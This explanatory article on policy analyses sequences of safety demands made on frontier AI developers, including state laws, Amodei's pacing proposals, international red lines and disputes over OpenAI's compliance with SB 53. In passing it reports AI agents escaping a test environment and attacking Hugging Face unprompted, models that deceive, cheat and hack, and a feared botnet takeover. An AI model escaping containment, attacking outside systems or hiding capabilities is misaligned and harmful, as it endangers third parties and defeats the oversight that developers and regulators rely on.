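# Escalation ladders for demands on frontier AI developers: which demands to make first, and what they lead to

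## What is an escalation ladder of demands, and what do AI developers already accept?

An escalation ladder of demands is a planned sequence of requests to an organisation, in which each request requires the organisation to give up more than the one before. In AI policy, the organisation is usually a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Campaign groups, employees, legislators and some of the companies' own leaders ask frontier developers for safety measures that range from publishing a policy to stopping development at a set point. Advocates disagree about the order of these requests, because an early success can make a harder demand easier to win or can give the company an easy way to look responsible.

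### The basic terms

A demand is a specific change that a group inside or outside a developer asks it to make. "Publish the safety test results for every new model" is a demand, while "take safety seriously" is too vague to check whether the company complied. Each demand in a ladder is a rung. On a short AI ladder, a developer would first publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. It would then let an outside auditor check whether it follows the framework, and finally it would stop training any model that passes a danger level named in the framework.

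A hook is something an early demand creates that a later demand can use, such as a text, a date, a right of access or a legal duty. In the ladder above, the published framework is the hook, because an auditor needs a written standard to audit against.

Relabeling means claiming to meet a demand by describing existing practices in the demand's terms, without changing them. For example, a developer whose own staff already test its models could rename them an independent evaluation team and announce that it now accepts independent evaluation. The sociologist Soule (2021) distinguishes concrete concessions from symbolic concessions and symbolic gestures, and relabeling belongs with the symbolic kinds. Real cases are harder to classify. Much of SB 53, California's AI safety law, codifies practices that the major companies already claimed to follow, according to Brookings' *What is California's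 AI safety law*. Such a law changes little conduct on its first day, but it turns companies' claims into legal duties that later demands can build on.

Escalating demands also differs from escalating pressure, which is the subject of the activist guide *Escalate strategically*, from Beautiful Trouble. In one of its cases, a 2017 campaign in Bushenyi, in western Uganda, increased the pressure while keeping the same demand, a commission to handle the problems of government workers. Its members began with talks, then sued, marched, shut down the district headquarters and threatened to shut the courthouse too. They won their case that July. In the guide's Kenyan case, demands and pressure escalated together, as Wangari Maathai's Greenbelt Movement went from planting trees to occupying parks to mass action against the Moi dictatorship.

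### Four ways a demand can rise

A demand can become stronger in its content (what it restricts), verification (who checks compliance), consequences (what happens after a breach) and coverage (how many developers it applies to).

| Dimension | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Publish a policy of the company's own design | Halt training above a stated level of capability |
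| Verification | The company reports on itself | Outside assessors have continuing access inside the company |
| Consequence | Bad publicity | Fines, or a court order that stops a release |
| Coverage | One company | Every developer above a certain size |

A demand can be strong in one respect and weak in others. A single company's promise to stop training at a given danger level is about as strong in content as a demand can be, but it is weak in every other respect if the company alone judges whether a model has reached that level and can withdraw the promise when it likes. The 2026 Illinois audit law is nearly the opposite, because it requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors, but they check each company against its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The framework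 that leading AI companies and the White House settled on in August 2026 lets the government examine frontier models, but it is voluntary (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

Campaigners can therefore escalate their demands on one dimension while keeping the others fixed. The campaigns against caged egg production expanded coverage in this way. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded such work, most major farm animal groups agreed to press a single issue, and they took it first to foodservice companies, then to fast food chains, food manufacturers and grocers. Each company that agreed put competitive pressure on others in its industry. An AI campaign could similarly ask one developer after another for an identical audit clause. But there are few frontier developers, so the campaign would have far fewer early adopters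 with which to shame the rest.

### Three meanings of "binding"

People who call a commitment binding may mean that breaking it would damage the company's reputation, that someone could enforce it under a contract, or that the state could enforce it by law. Much of the apparent agreement about "binding" safety commitments depends on people not saying which of these they mean.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is enforced through reputation. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps harsher treatment from the federal government, since the text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

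If a developer breaks a commitment it made in a contract, the other party has a remedy. A bank that buys an AI system could require the developer to hand over every outside safety evaluation, and could keep the right to cancel if the developer fails to do so. An investor could set similar terms for its investment. But a campaign group is normally not a party to the contract, so it cannot sue over a breach, and the parties can agree to drop the clause without asking it.

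Legal force comes from a statute and an official who can enforce it. Under the Illinois law, the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These fines are trivial for a company that investors value at a trillion dollars or more. A public finding that the company broke the law would probably hurt it more than the fine, so even a legal duty works partly through reputation.

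A binding limit, in the strict sense, is a restriction on training or release that the developer cannot lift on its own without legal or contractual consequences. A commitment backed only by reputation does not meet that test, and Anthropic has already dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

### Who makes demands, and with what leverage

Campaign groups have no formal power over a developer. Their main tool is disruption, through protests, boycotts and publicity that interfere with a company's income or routines. King (2011) expects disruption to be especially important against corporations, because a few senior managers make the decisions and outsiders have few other ways to influence them.

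Employees have more leverage because they know what happens inside the company, are costly to replace, and can leave for a competitor. But internal objection alone may achieve little. Basu recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the White House accord, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees gain leverage when they can credibly threaten to resign or speak out, so the whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois laws matter for later demands as well as current ones.

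Customers can withhold revenue. A hospital group or government department with a large contract has more influence than thousands of individual subscribers, and it can write its conditions into a tender. Investors can withhold capital, and they already have information about the risks. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". It is unclear whether investors would refuse money on such grounds. In the same week, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

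Legislators can turn a request into a legal duty for every developer above a set size, and attorneys general can take violators to court. This is the strongest leverage on the list, and companies work hard to shape the laws. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of talks that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The federal government has also opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

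The prospect of legislation can also prompt companies to make offers. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then bar states from making their own rules, which is called preemption. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as "reverse federalism". The offer indicates what one large developer will accept, but depending on how broad the preemption was, states could lose the power to adopt stronger rules, and advocates would have to win every later demand at the federal level.

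### When does a company concede?

Corporate campaigners, particularly those who won animal welfare pledges from food companies, often model the target's decision as a comparison between what it expects to lose by holding out (*D*) and what it expects to lose by conceding (*C*). The company concedes when *D* ≥ *C*, though it has to guess at both. *D* includes lost sales, management time, departing staff and the risk of worse regulation. *C* includes the direct expense of the measure and the worry that giving in will mark the company as an easy target. A ladder makes that worry reasonable, because a company that can foresee the later demands will count part of the loss it expects from them when it decides about the first.

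The sociologist Joseph Luders distinguishes disruption costs, which a social movement causes, from concession costs, which follow from granting its demands, and derives four responses from them. A target follows local custom when both costs are low. It gives way when only disruption costs are high, and resists when only concession costs are high. When both are high, it vacillates between token concessions, negotiation and repression. This last case matters for AI because it predicts that strong pressure behind a demand with high concession costs will produce something that looks like agreement, and relabeling is a very easy token concession to make.

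Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters*, tested the model on Northern Ireland in 1968. The government there answered civil rights protests with a five-point plan that promised fairer housing allocation but withheld universal suffrage in local elections. The plan split the movement. Moderate groups called a truce, while the radical student group People's Democracy planned another march. William Craig, the minister of home affairs, faced high costs whether or not he conceded, so under the model he should have wavered, but he resisted throughout and lost his post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model should also account for ideology and emotion. This applies to AI companies too, since some of their leaders hold strong views about the technology. Basu calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, so he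 may judge *C* differently from a rival with the same finances.

Soule collects several estimates of how large *D* can become. Woolworth's estimated that the 1960 sit-ins halved its profits, and Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott. Across many movements between 1962 and 1990, protest left stock returns about 1 percent lower than expected.

The main objection to using this method on AI developers is that *C*, the cost of conceding, may be very large and hard to estimate. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient and can calculate the increase in advance. A developer that slows down may lose its place in a race whose prize its investors value in the trillions of dollars, and nobody can say how large that loss would be. In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. A protest campaign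 that reduced that value by 1 percent, or $14 billion, would be extraordinarily successful. But if meeting the demand lowered the company's expected value by 5 percent, conceding would cost $70 billion, and the company would hold out. Applying findings from listed companies of the last century to OpenAI gives only a rough estimate, but the ratio between the two losses matters more than the dollar amounts.

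Campaigners who think the method can still work reply that the race also raises *D*. If a lead of a few months is so valuable, anything that delays a developer by a few months is a serious threat. They would therefore focus less on a developer's public image and more on its staff, schedule and exposure to regulation, where it is sensitive. When a group of senior researchers leaves for a competitor, it damages both the developer's staffing and its schedule.

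This reply is sound for the lower rungs and weaker for the upper ones. A campaign that can credibly threaten three months of delay may well win an audit that takes three weeks of staff time. By the same reasoning, it cannot win a year's pause, because the company would lose more time by agreeing than by refusing. Regulation avoids this problem better than the other two. A law that covers every competitor lowers *C*, since no developer falls behind its rivals by obeying, and the lobbying over the state laws suggests that companies take the threat seriously. There is less evidence on staff, and the warnings that OpenAI's executives brushed aside are a reason not to assume that employees prevail just because the company needs them.

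### The starting position in December 2026

- Leading developers publish safety frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on regulation that requires developers to implement and publish them.
- California, New York and Illinois have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, an approach that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls the right starting point for a fast-changing technology.
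- Illinois has the first state law that requires independent audits of frontier developers, beginning in 2028.
- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia have signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports.
- No general binding limit stops frontier developers from training or releasing a model above a set level of capability.

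## What sequences of demands have been proposed?

Between June 2025 and December 2026, academics, legislators, employees, campaign groups and the head of Anthropic proposed ways to go beyond the safety frameworks that frontier developers already publish. Some start with public information, others with outside access to companies, tools for slowing down, government standards, or international prohibitions. Few set a strict timetable, and several expect their steps to overlap.

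### Disclosure, then verification, then standards

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an early bill on frontier AI safety, and asked three experts from Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to help the state develop guardrails for generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the resulting advice the following June under the motto "trust but verify".

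They start with disclosure because governments know too little to write good detailed rules. AI companies share no norms about what to publish, and outsiders often cannot tell how a developer obtained its data, how it tested a model or what the model did after release. Waiting for certainty is risky too, since early choices about a technology can lock in its later course, as happened with the internet. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour policies that generate evidence for later policies. Their proposals fall into three steps:

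1. Developers publish information. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) lists the areas: risks and their mitigation, cybersecurity, assessments before release, effects after release, and the sources of training data.
2. Outsiders check it. The law protects whistleblowers and gives third-party evaluators a safe harbour, which shields them from legal action for testing a company's models in good faith. A reporting system collects cases of harm after release.
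3. Officials act on what they learn. They use existing powers where those are enough, and seek new ones where the reports reveal a gap.

Bommasani and colleagues describe their principles as a package and do not endorse a particular bill, so a state need not finish one step before it starts the next.

SB 53, California's 2025 law, put much of this approach into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's starting point as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while a late one may leave society exposed. Because companies hold much of the expertise, under SB 53 they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, has since moved to Anthropic.

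Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and want more to follow. They expect California to need a stronger system of outside evaluation, fuller incident reports to the government, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building their successors. This sequence is meant to produce better-informed legislation, and a person can support it without favouring any particular limit on development.

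On 3 September 2026, the five lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Pacing means deliberately slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The sponsors want the companies to negotiate the framework together and let third parties verify it. They expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, so they want the companies to start without waiting for a statute. They say the framework would not replace state, federal or international action.

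### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Nine days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published his own pacing plan.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

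His plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives outside assessors, such as the research organisation METR, continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.
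3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that those governments comply.

Amodei puts evaluators first because they make it possible to verify any later promise to slow down. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The plan escalates mostly in how many parties it covers. One company can take the first step alone, the second requires an industry to agree, and the third requires rival states to agree.

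He adds that some steps may be much harder than others and that they "do not need to be taken strictly in order." The White House took one out of order later in September, when it agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, well before the democracies had any common limit on the pace of development.

The plan is meant to gain time for safety research. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the day were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend them on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend.

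On 30 November he moved on to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

- a duty on developers to assess the risks of their models
- tests and audits
- outside evaluators embedded in each company
- a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors
- a slower pace for frontier development as a whole

The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed length as 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

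Embedded evaluators came first in the September plan but are third in the November list. Amodei presents the five principles as parts of one law, so their order is not a schedule for adopting them. The list still runs from duties that some states already impose to direct limits on development.

Anthropic acts first by voluntarily adopting parts of the framework, which it hopes to formalise over time, and it asks legislators for rules that bind everyone. Amodei calls the theory behind this a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts competitive pressure on the rest. For example, he tells new recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

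Both plans exclude a halt. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would reverse the order. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiating an international slowdown, and resuming slowly only if China seems determined to race regardless. The group believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

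### Build the tools, then decide whether to slow down

On 28 July 2026, about six weeks before his September essay, Amodei and more than a thousand other employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of three short paragraphs. Its only request, which is more limited than the essay's, is that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

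This implies a two-stage sequence in which governments and companies first develop the means to slow AI development together and later decide whether to use them. The signatories believe that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that society may need more time when that happens. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the statement, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without advance preparation governments would either fail to coordinate in an emergency or have to use much worse methods to do so.

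He also thinks that separating preparation from the decision to slow down helps politically, because people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. The signatories' comments support this. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks that companies must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, but considers it negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI employee, Jason Wolfe, would begin with stronger domestic transparency, because voters and officials cannot make decisions about a process they cannot see. He would also build the capacity for international agreements, so his proposal comes close to combining California's sequence with this one.

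*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In a saved copy of the statement, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The total has since reached 1,386. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Support was uneven. An early count that Mowshowitz reproduces found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8 percent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind unit (1.9 percent), using staff headcounts from LinkedIn. xAI was conspicuously absent.

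The statement leaves out most of what a second stage would need. It has no deadline, no description of the tools and no condition that would trigger a slowdown, and it includes no action for the signatories' own employers to take. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls its language careful and slightly vague. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that they wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party when the time came, rather than a pause itself.

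Some critics said the signatories were addressing the wrong party. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web, replied that the companies "could just stop". The signatories had already argued in the text that competitive pressure prevents any one company from doing so.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, objected that the statement understates the danger. He thinks the public can take "emerging risks" to mean models that escape their test environments, while many signatories have human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, but he thinks the ambiguity is reasonable to accept in exchange for so many signatures.

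### Everything at once

On 16 September 2026, four days after Nolan reported Amodei's first plan, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in the US Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter. Its signatories range from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the Institute for Family Studies. They want any federal law on frontier AI to do three things together:

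- It should empower the government, and not the companies, to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- It should require independent audits of models and of the way companies develop them.
- It should set a national minimum and leave states free to add stronger rules.

The signatories want more than further disclosure. They acknowledge that voluntary agreements have made frontier development more visible, but argue that this transparency is not enough without binding standards and that companies decide how much to disclose. They cite the summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblower accounts, and accuse companies of repeatedly breaking public trust.

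The state laws help explain why the three parts belong together. An audit duty like the one in Illinois would be much stronger if the government wrote the standards rather than each developer. Without audits, companies would be left to report on their own compliance with those standards. The signatories also explicitly reject preemption that replaces strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

ARI and its allies call this package the "minimum threshold" for a federal framework. They think other measures, such as whistleblower protections and further safety rules for children's chatbots, also deserve attention, but they don't include them in the minimum. They leave it to the government to decide what the standards should restrict, and they do not ask for a pause. Two of the individual signatories, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, come from organisations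 that take a more drastic view of the danger. For them, the letter is an opening position, and later demands can build on the right of states to go further.

### Prohibitions first

*Global Call for AI Red Lines* (French Center for AI Safety [CeSIA] and The Future Society, 2025) starts with prohibitions. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines, which are bans on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its organisers launched it at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, a year before the Senate letter. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations now support it.

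The campaign endorses no particular list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its examples include bans on letting AI systems decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, releasing AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and building systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another example is a ban on AI that humans cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

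Two arguments support this order. The first is that rival states can at least agree on prohibitions, because even hostile governments want to avoid a disaster that crosses borders. The second, from the organisers' launch post for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, is that common red lines would replace each company's own risk threshold with a shared one. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies pledged to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. But a company can still set that point too high or not set it at all, and a cautious company then loses ground to its rivals.

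The organisers suggested several complementary routes, which they roughly dated:

1. A group of willing countries promotes the idea in forums such as the G7, G20 and BRICS, while a UN scientific panel identifies red lines that inspectors could verify.
2. States endorse a first set at the AI summit in India in February 2026.
3. A UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 produces a clear list after consulting scientists, companies and civil society.
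4. By the end of 2026, a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers opens the way to treaty negotiations.

The call asks for an operational agreement with strong enforcement by the end of 2026, but under the suggested timetable negotiations would only have started by then. In an update written before the Geneva meeting, CeSIA and The Future Society report six workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six areas of risk came up at every workshop, but the organisers do not report an agreed list.

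Most verification would come after the prohibitions. Governments would write the treaty into national law, license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could then check compliance across countries. The Senate letter includes audits in its opening demand, but here they follow from a treaty.

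A reader of the launch post saw a danger in this order. The organisers had cited the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 as a success, but the reader pointed out that its verification was weak and that the Soviet Union had violated it. The organisers replied that they had asked for verification and enforcement because they knew of this problem. Their website now also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

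The organisers also left the word "extinction" out of the call, because they expected it to keep most heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote about losing meaningful human control instead.

### The sequences compared

Many people support more than one of these sequences. Pachocki and Kokotajlo both signed the red lines call. Pachocki also signed the employee statement, and Kokotajlo also signed the Senate letter. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, supports the red lines call and the state legislators' request for a pacing framework. A person can back several first steps at once, particularly when each needs a different institution to act.

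| Sequence | What comes first | What must already be in place | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust but verify (Bommasani and colleagues) | Public disclosure by developers | Companies that can manage their own risks, and officials able to check their claims | State legislators and regulators |
| Three steps (Amodei) | Embedded evaluators | Competent evaluators, and a company willing to admit them | One developer, then its rivals in democratic countries, then governments worldwide |
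| Five principles (Amodei) | Risk assessment, within a single law | Political support for the law, and early examples of voluntary compliance | Legislators, with Anthropic acting ahead of them |
| Tools before the decision (*Pacing the Frontier*) | Technical and governance tools for slowing down | Enough time to build them, and governments willing to cooperate | The US government, with other countries |
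| Everything at once (ARI) | Government standards, mandatory audits and protection for state laws | A federal authority able to write and enforce technical standards | The US Congress |
| Prohibitions first (*Global Call for AI Red Lines*) | An international list of banned uses and behaviours | Agreement among rival states on which risks are unacceptable | National governments, then an international inspection body |

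## What can advocates do later with a published safety framework?

Once a developer has published a safety framework, critics can quote it when the company departs from it, regulators can require the company to follow it, and campaigners can ask competitors to match it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in September 2023. They add that these documents became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable.

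OpenAI's critics used its framework in July 2026, after the company's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The *Preparedness Framework* sets two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the model behind the attack met the Critical definition for cybersecurity. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), he asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards in place before going further. He could ask such specific questions only because OpenAI had published the definition.

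In August, OpenAI announced that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level, and paused some internal work on it until the company had stronger security controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). There is no evidence that the critics caused that decision, but anyone could compare it with the company's written rule.

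A published text works as a hook only under certain conditions:

- **Checkable wording.** An outsider can tell whether the company did what it promised. "We give every new model a risk score from one to three" is checkable, and "we assess models as appropriate" is not.
- **A date or trigger.** The promise falls due at a known moment, such as the release of a model. Otherwise the company can always say that it is still working on it.
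- **A party able to complain.** Someone has both the information to spot a breach and a place to take it.
- **A cost for breach.** The company loses money, customers or legal standing if the complaint is right.
- **Limits on silent revision.** The company can't rewrite the promise unnoticed and then claim to have kept it.

### How SB 53 makes a company's own policy binding

California's SB 53 at least partly meets most of these conditions. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing the more demanding SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates,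 had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Duty | Who has it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year, and publish material changes with a justification within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report on a model | All frontier developers, with summaries of risk assessments from the large ones | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
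| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services or, in urgent cases, another suitable authority |

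The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, but it doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are enough. The state can therefore hold each company to the standard in its own text.

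Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A watchdog group can publish an accusation and hope the state takes it up. Employees are better placed, because the law protects them when they report violations or serious dangers. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will learn little from them, although the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

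Legislators weakened several of these provisions before the bill passed. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a proposal for yearly outside audits starting in 2030. The enacted law doesn't require them, but Illinois has since adopted its own version. A later analysis by the committee lists other weakening changes. Legislators lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption, and replaced public risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which mattered a year later.

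### The first test: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release broke SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with High cyber capability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that SB 53 now obliged OpenAI to follow its own framework, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s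 claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case could set a precedent.

OpenAI argued that the safeguards are required only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. It acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and based its judgment of the model on proxy tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

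Calvin read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped the rankings for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, not as part of it.

Outsiders were already unsure about the clause in April 2025, when the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggers safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and then only for large-scale use inside the company. This supports OpenAI's statement that the text was unclear. It also means the company had about ten months to fix it.

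The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 percent of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI said the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also applied different standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because tests had not demonstrated any. Had it used the first, more cautious standard for autonomy too, the safeguards would probably have applied.

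### What the authorities have done since

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The actions it has announced since then concern later incidents.

The Midas Project made a second accusation against OpenAI in September 2026. That May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework as the policy that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control). *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied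 with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through its system cards and frameworks.

This complaint is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can open a system card and look for a tier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company already estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. If OpenAI made such an estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish at least a summary. If it made no estimate, it may have broken its duty to follow the framework.

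State officials acted against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, relying mostly on older laws. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve its records, including any policies on safe testing, and asked it to stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could show it had them under control. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, the states with frontier safety laws, did not sign.

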